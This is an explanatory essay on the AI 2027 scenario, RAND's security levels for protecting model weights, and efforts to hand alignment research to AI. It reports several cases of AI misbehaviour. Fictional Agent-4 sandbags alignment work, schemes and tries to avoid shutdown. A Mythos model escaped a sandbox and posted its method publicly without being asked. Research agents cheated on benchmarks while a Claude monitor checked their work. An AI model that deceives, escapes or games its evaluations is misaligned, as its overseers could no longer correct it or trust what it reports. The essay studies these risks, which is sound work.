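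By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make algorithmic progress about 50 times faster. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty mainly where someone could check it. It ends up with its own goals, especially to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4 but can't follow its reasoning. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

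Two odd results then alarm the safety team. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but management hesitates because DeepCent is so close behind.

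In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It is the first body with authority to stop the project, but Agent-4 already controls much of the company's daily operation when the committee begins work. The committee has to vote on whether to pause, with circumstantial evidence and a rival two months behind. It could have paused on weak evidence if the lead had been longer, and it would not have had to guess if Agent-4's reasoning had been readable.

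### Two endings

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Builds a successor loyal to itself | Contradicts itself under questioning; the company shuts it down |
| Next models | Beyond human understanding | Reason in English until people and AI have found a better training method |
| China | The two countries' misaligned AIs strike a deal against humanity | The race goes on until the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty |
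| By 2030 | AI kills nearly everyone | Humanity survives, perhaps under the control of a very small group |

In the race ending, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear while the problem remains. The successor is superb at giving advice and even better at office politics, and it wins the trust of the company and then of the government. By the end of 2027, about two months after the vote, people have probably lost their last plausible chance of control, though nobody gets hurt until 2030.

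A great deal has to go right in the slowdown ending:

- Agent-4's copies lose their shared memory and then tell inconsistent lies, and none of them escapes.
- Several dozen outside alignment researchers join within weeks and bet on readable reasoning, which works. The price is a model that speeds up research 20 times, where Agent-4 managed 70.
- The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to close the rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%, which makes up for the delay.
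- By January 2028 the enlarged team has a training method that actually gives a model the intended goals.
- China considers going to war over its growing disadvantage and decides against it.
- Nobody on the committee uses the AI to seize power.

Even then the slowdown is short, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April 2028, six months after the vote. AI has written most of the argument that the system is safe, and the alignment team knows it has only one try. Some members beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is still close behind.

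Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ending their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, but say it "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for". It depends on luck and on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could fix alignment. It also gives control of the most powerful technology in the world to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, some of whom fantasize about taking over the world, a possibility the scenario calls "terrifyingly plausible". It matters enormously whom a perfectly obedient AI obeys. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that many others, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and invite them to write ten pages on what success would look like.

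The group has since questioned parts of its story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. It also departs from the slowdown ending's account of how OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. A company with close American rivals could lack time to pause even if nobody had stolen anything.

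### How closely events have followed it

In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario reaches full automation of coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028, in line with what the AI Futures Project concluded in April. The committee's vote would fall in early 2029 at the same pace.

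That average covers very different results. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that by the graders' own estimate, the speedup AI was giving to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The leading companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction, though a reply under the article, apparently from one of the graders, says it has since passed the scenario's figure. The blog's objection is strong because almost everything that happens in the scenario in 2027 follows from faster research, and very little from data centres or revenue.

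From METR's November report, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario counts only algorithmic progress, which it treats as about half of all AI progress, so 1.7 corresponds to about 2.4 on its scale. OpenBrain passes that point around January 2027, or in March according to Greenblatt's comparison, which Jurkovic cites. On this one measure, at one company, the real speed-up has gone from far behind the scenario's to slightly ahead of it in less than a year. Either AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates is badly off.

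The qualitative record is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, but the claim has independent support. Anthropic's coding agent reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. The scenario was too optimistic about coding benchmarks. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, as did Jurkovic, who later admitted that this was too high. It also expected one American company to be clearly in front.

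### Criticism of the forecast

The date of 2027 relied heavily on METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. Steady doubling every four months would have fallen far short, because it multiplies the horizon only about 54-fold in the 23 months from April 2025. To reach even one working year, or about 2,000 hours, by March 2027, the best models of April 2025 would have needed a horizon of about 37 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The forecast could therefore hold only if the doubling got much faster or full automation of coding required a much shorter horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

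The AI Futures Project has accepted much of this criticism. In July 2025 it moved the forecast's median a year and a half later. In December it replaced a published graph because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve. It also released a new model that month with longer timelines, which it attributed in large part to assuming smaller gains in research speed before coding is fully automated. METR's report suggests that this last correction may have gone too far.

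The group's main defence of the date is that its medians were always later than 2027. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, with about four in five of the futures the group considered plausible being slower. That is reasonable, but the title and the monthly dates gave many readers a different impression, and the group added a note in November 2025 to correct it.

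Other critics think society will slow things down. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* points to the "enormous inertia in the real world". Like Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption, this is mainly an objection to the endings, because Agent-4 goes wrong before any customer has used it. The later events depend on governments waiving the usual rules and on car factories switching to robots, with close to a million made a month by mid-2028 in the slowdown ending. If that took ten years longer, people would have more time to notice a hostile AI, although in the race ending hardly anyone is still looking for one.

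*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's blog post, makes three checkable counter-predictions: by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary will have happened, AI won't be meaningfully improving itself, and AI won't have fully automated AI research. The first and third remain open, but METR's findings already cast doubt on the second, depending on what counts as meaningful self-improvement while people still direct the work.

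### Why a detailed story can mislead

A more detailed story is easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as written. People often judge a chain of events more probable than one of its links, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the scenario needs five things: the theft, a thin lead, unreadable reasoning, a misaligned Agent-4 and a vote to race. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible may put the chance much higher. That matters because, according to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the story, including the US vice president.

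In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to consider. He says this has value even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

A disaster does not need this exact chain of events. The theft in February 2027 matters mainly because it leaves OpenBrain with little time to spare. A close American rival would have the same effect, so a thin lead is more likely than the theft itself. It makes sense to use the scenario to ask how likely a company is to have both an AI it can't verify and a rival too close to let it stop.

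The slowdown ending is more vulnerable to the objection because most of the items on its list have to go right together and have few substitutes.

### The follow-up

The group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the plan mentioned earlier, on 9 July 2026. It recommends a course of action, which *AI 2027* did not. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

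Most of the conditions it adds respond to something that goes wrong in *AI 2027*. Both countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and can verify the ban, so neither has to race because the other might. Companies disclose what they are doing, whereas OpenBrain kept its work secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their safety work. Several companies in several countries advance together, so that none of them, and no small committee, holds all the power. The plan also deliberately slows algorithmic progress so that most gains come from additional computing power, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can track ideas.

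According to Semafor, people who want faster AI development reject the plan's premise that superintelligence would be so dangerous. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that the plan doesn't go far enough. If researchers can still publish freely, he said, someone may find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence runs on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. He would make it a crime to spread such knowledge. Someone replying on the project's side said that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety arguments, but did not rule out stricter measures. Another participant pointed out that even if the discovery were kept secret, both governments might know of the algorithm, and each could then run it without the other finding out. The plan's verification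 would therefore work only while dangerous AI needs more computing power than a country can hide.

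## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels and where laboratories stand

Plan A asks AI companies to be open about nearly everything except their model weights. The exception makes sense because most of a developer's safeguards are outside the model. Staff watch for misuse, filters block dangerous requests, and the company can withdraw a model that behaves badly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

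Stealing a model's weights also spares the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, the amount reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output.

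A theft can also erase a lead that the developer might have used for safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months in general, and the gap between leading American companies at only a few months. A company nine months ahead can take three months to check whether its model is safe and still be ahead. If the rival has a copy of that model, the same three months could put the company behind, which is roughly OpenBrain's position after the fictional theft in *AI 2027*.

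### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that include running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers and bribing staff. Most of the 38 methods have precedents outside AI.

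The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker against a victim with only ordinary commercial security. The scores are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below.

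| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, an insider threat programme |
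| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can run over 100 a year | Limits built into hardware, advanced vetting of staff |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

At level 3, defenders must assume that an attacker may already be inside, so they give fewer people access to the weights and leave fewer ways to reach them. At level 4, the attacker is a state that may know of many software flaws nobody else has found, so at critical points defenders can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware to enforce security.

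One level 4 measure limits how fast data can leave the building, so that files as large as model weights take a long time to copy out. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the only outside connection physically cannot carry more than one megabyte per second. Copying the model out would take at least 23 days, even for an attacker who controlled every computer inside, giving defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate work.

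Level 5 requires the company to keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. The company must also develop critical hardware and software itself or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, 25% would get through two layers, 6% through four and 0.4% through eight. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one corrupt administrator had access to six of the eight layers, only two would still protect the weights from that person.

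RAND defines level 5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Level 5 might also not be enough for long, because it is defined against today's states and their current priorities. A state might try much harder to steal an AI that made its own research ten times as fast.

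### Where the laboratories stand

RAND warns that deciding whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial. Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security* (May 2025) that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She co-leads an effort to define level 5, so she knows the field well, but this was a personal estimate and is now a year and a half old.

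The companies' commitments at the time were also modest. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That would leave those models exposed to criminal syndicates and DeepMind's own staff. According to Nevo, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since.

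*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that security at the frontier companies still doesn't match the capabilities of the models they use internally. It was written after Anthropic showed that its Mythos model could find many serious software flaws, which made the companies' servers a more attractive target.

Anthropic has described more of its recent work than the 2025 commitments would suggest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, combined proposals for legislation with steps the company was taking on its own. Mathur reports these security measures:

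- Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mynavi News adds that their use has become mandatory for those models.
- It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing software from other companies with its own, which Claude helps to write.
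- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also delayed its next training run, partly to work on security. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

All of this comes from the company itself. The measures are plausible and some are expensive, but Mathur's report doesn't assign a RAND level to any of them or cite an outside check. Restricted clusters resemble what RAND recommends at levels 3 and 4, but an outsider can't tell from the name alone how many people can reach the weights or what would stop one of them from copying the files. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's,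 who might be able to find out.

The figure of 18,000 is especially hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei says it is representative of what AI is finding across the industry, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was unusually careless. The company may still be insecure, because the figure counts only the flaws that were repaired.

Few leaks are publicly known. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. The Blaze's *Anthropic says its own new model is too dangerous for the public* (2026) quotes a reporter who said Anthropic accidentally uploaded a file that exposed some of Claude's source code, which is separate from the model's weights.

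Amodei says no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the new measures. But the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public, and the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years.

### The parts that take years

In 2024 RAND called level 5 "currently not possible". It did not say when a company could reach that level, only that some of the work might take years and would probably need help from the national security community. A year later Nevo still thought the United States was years from protecting its AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a national programme lasting two to three years.

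The most specific target is level 5 security by 2028 or 2029, set in the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which was first published in March and updated in June. Its 43 requirements adapt the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI, and this first version focuses on measures that must be planned years ahead. The task force is a non-profit group of over 50 participants. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, they include decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders.

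Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it, even from whoever runs the machine, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next strategic step. But the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that vendors don't claim their commercial products can withstand physical attacks. Researchers have demonstrated designs that remove the dependence on a separate processor, but these still have to become products that a company can buy by the hundred thousand.

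According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He would begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototypes that run models without training them. The government and industry would then build full-scale sites together, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on lessons from the previous one, which limits how much extra money can shorten the sequence.

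Staff vetting could require changes to employment law, though Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. Securing the supply chain is also slow, because somebody has to trace each component from manufacture to installation, identify those that a hostile country could tamper with, and find replacements. A company that discovers the problem after installing chips in a data centre can't fix it with a software update.

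Governments are also still writing the rules. NIST, the US government's standards agency, released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft in July. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to a workshop agenda published by NIST (2026), RAND was due to present a standard for level 3 and Thiergart the one for level 5. So even level 3, which RAND described in 2024, was still getting a formal standard two years later.

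If the Task Force meets its target at the end of 2028, preparation will take about 24 months from now. The earlier worked example assumed the same preparation time and gave a 40% chance of finishing in time if the median arrival is 18 months away. That estimate may be too high, because a model could become worth a state's top-priority effort to steal well before superintelligence.

The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, so that they don't have to pay its full cost before they need it. But if takeoff lasts only six months, a company that waits for it to start would finish securing its models just as takeoff ends. To secure them sooner, the company would have to begin the switch while the need was still in doubt.

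RAND advises organizations to implement one security level properly before investing in the next, unless they need several levels within a few years. In that case, it recommends starting the slowest parts of the higher levels at once, alongside the basic work.

### What security costs

The higher levels slow research down. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. At level 5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not handle the volume of data in AI work, and that shutting down machines to contain an intrusion wastes valuable computing time.

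None of these sources measures the overall slowdown, but a hypothetical case shows why a company might hesitate. Suppose a company loses 2.4 months of progress because level 4 security slows its research by 20% for a year, and a theft would wipe out its six-month lead. Counting only its lead, the company gains from the security only if it cuts that year's chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, because 2.4 is 40% of 6. With a slowdown of 5%, the threshold would be 10 points.

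The calculation leaves out the harm the theft would do to everyone else. Nevo says companies spend too little on security partly because they bear only a fraction of the total harm. His other reason is that a company that invests heavily puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. A shared requirement would remove much of this second problem, since all of the companies would slow down together. Cutting off direct access to the weights would also disrupt research much less if researchers could do most of their work through an interface that never exposes the full weights.

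### AI that finds vulnerabilities

When RAND wrote its report, searching a large company's software for flaws took scarce experts a long time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes how much this has changed. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had discovered serious flaws by the thousand, and that none of the major operating systems or browsers was free of them. It restricted the model to about 50 organizations, mostly so that they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model.

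A frontier laboratory is better placed than most defenders because it can use its strongest model to test its own systems before anyone else has the model. The model can also rewrite risky components. In 2025 Nevo wanted the Pentagon's research agency to develop techniques for replacing insecure software, and Amodei now says that Claude is speeding up that kind of work at Anthropic.

Attackers can also use AI to find vulnerabilities, and unlike defenders they don't need to fix them. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* notes that most of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced them. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher known for scepticism about such claims, told security experts in March that the balance between attackers and defenders over the past two decades was probably ending. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm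 the Government's Nerves* reports that he had found many flaws in the Linux operating system with AI, having never found one before.

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, and state attackers were partly distinguished from criminals by their large stock of flaws that defenders had not discovered. If AI gives criminals such a stock, a system that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if the company has kept up every measure on RAND's list.

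Whether defenders eventually catch up depends partly on how many flaws there are. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos describes an optimistic case, in which the number of flaws is huge but finite, and a pessimistic one, in which every new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. A company could get some evidence by searching twice. Suppose the first search finds 18,000 flaws, and a second, independent search finds 1,000, of which 900 were already on the list. This suggests that the first search caught about 90% of all the flaws, and that the total is about 20,000. That estimate would be much too low if the two searches used models that miss the same flaws, and it would mean very little in Stamos's pessimistic case.

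Defenders can also design systems that survive flaws they haven't found. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* analyses 70 breaches and concludes that three measures could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: logins tied to hardware, running only approved code, and blocking outgoing connections by default. That is one analyst's judgement in hindsight, but all three measures are familiar, and a company can adopt them before it knows where its flaws are. The same article reports that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's analysis of the attack, so it had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

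A model could also steal its own weights. Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sealed test environment and contact one of them. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. It didn't copy its weights, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company can become an insider threat, and the episode supports that warning. Physical limits on how much data can leave would work against both human thieves and escaping models.

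AI therefore probably shortens the software work and could help a good deal with reaching level 3. But faster software repairs hardly bring level 5 closer, because the slowest tasks there are building facilities, producing new chips and vetting people.

### Do secure weights buy enough time?

Even perfect security might achieve little if developers soon release equivalent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. On that estimate, spending tens of billions of dollars on security would delay a thief by only about four months, after which they could download a model about as good as the one they failed to steal.

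The delay matters more when progress is fast. At the rate METR measured for Anthropic's models, four months bring as much progress as seven or eight months did before October 2025. During a takeoff, four months could cover most of the period when the developer needs to test its automated researchers. The published lag is also based on models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a thief who stole one could gain considerably more than that lag.

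Developers also choose whether to publish. One that considers its next model too dangerous can keep the weights private, or a government can require it to, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. These replies justify protecting the weights, but they don't show that security is enough. If open-weight developers stay four months behind and keep publishing, dangerous capabilities will spread however well the leading companies guard their own weights. Security then only delays their spread, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it for safety work.

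A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. RAND counts this among its 38 attack methods, and it can work through the same service that paying customers use. Limits on queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns make it harder, but RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well such defences would work. The copier still has to train a model, which takes time and computing power, and American export controls are meant to keep that computing power from Chinese developers. A competitor can't distil a model that only the company's own staff can query.

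Know-how is harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways techniques for building better AI can leak, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough. A connection that takes 23 days to transfer two terabytes can transfer a page of notes in a fraction of a second, and employees who change jobs can take what they know with them. RAND points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents and people.

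Someone who steals an insight, like someone who distills a model, still has to train a new model to benefit from it. Stolen weights can be used immediately, so protecting them is more urgent. Insights still matter, because a rival with plenty of chips could use them to catch up within one training run. Hobbhahn's plan requires companies to protect both.

Guarding insights also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a company's safety work, a problem that guarding weights mostly avoids. Outsiders can do this without a copy of the model, but they often need to know how the company trained it. This conflict led Anthropic, for example, to redact parts of METR's report. Plan A instead favors disclosure, even though rivals will learn from it.

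## Handing safety research to AI: a compute pledge and a 2026 experiment

Protecting model weights gives a developer time to make its next model safe, but someone still has to do the safety research. If AI development becomes several times faster, people working at their usual pace won't finish that research in time, so the leading proposal is to have AI do it. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run with vast amounts of computing power.

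Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a chain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Developers start with Agent 0, which can write code and run experiments, and confirm that it isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps them align its successor, Agent 1, and gather evidence on whether Agent 1 is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 helps align Agent 2, and people do less of the research with each generation. As long as each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to align it.

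The developers have to trust Agent 0 before it has done the research that would show whether they can, so people must vouch for it with the methods they already have. Any mistake can then carry over to later generations. If each safety assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Later agents might improve these odds by catching earlier mistakes, but a scheming agent could pass its goals on. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

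Jurkovic complained in 2024 that no company had a vision for safely handing safety research to AI or had committed computing power to it in advance. OpenAI had promised computing power in 2023, but by 2024 that promise had gone badly.

### OpenAI's 20%

In its announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Its main bet was a new team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike.

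The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources thought the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

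OpenAI could have kept the pledge as worded and still used almost all its computing power for other things when alignment research mattered most. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company doubled its computing power every year, it would have eight times as much by July 2026. Then 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

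Altman renewed the pledge in August 2024, promising at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That category is much broader than superintelligence alignment and might include filters on current products. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, still lists a 20% commitment among OpenAI's safety standards. It notes that OpenAI doesn't say how it measures computing power, what period the commitment covers or how anyone could verify it.

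Some newer commitments are in money or staff. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the AI Security Institute for independent research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund at about $34 million, less than half of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, as described above. These efforts are useful, but they don't determine how many chips the automated researchers will get for safety work during takeoff.

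A company could write this part of the takeoff plan, a checkable compute pledge, in a few days. The pledge would need to state what counts as safety research, what total the percentage refers to, and who may look at the records. But keeping the pledge is hard when the same chips could be training the next model and a rival is close behind.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Computing power only helps if AI can use it to do good alignment research. The best evidence that it can comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. An earlier Anthropic experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human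 researchers. The August study covers ten common failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it doesn't need |
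| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

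For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose contents the agents couldn't see. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

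The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3 of a 0.4 gap, or 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than an ordinary average when a method helps some benchmarks more than others. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the method scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

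The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results also improved in almost every case on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests.

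Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with technical AI safety experience (at least a year, and 2.5 years on average) to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, and the researchers earned $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

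The comparison is less one-sided than those figures suggest. The researchers submitted one version and never saw a score, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. Under the geometric mean, a single weak spot can cause this, and the idea's author might have fixed it after seeing the results. Anthropic's chart for deception compares 85% for Claude with 20% for people, which is an average over six researchers' ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

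Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, submitting the same method 150 times would produce a top score about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

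Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the methods reported as winners came from cheating. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the study relied on the model to supervise itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

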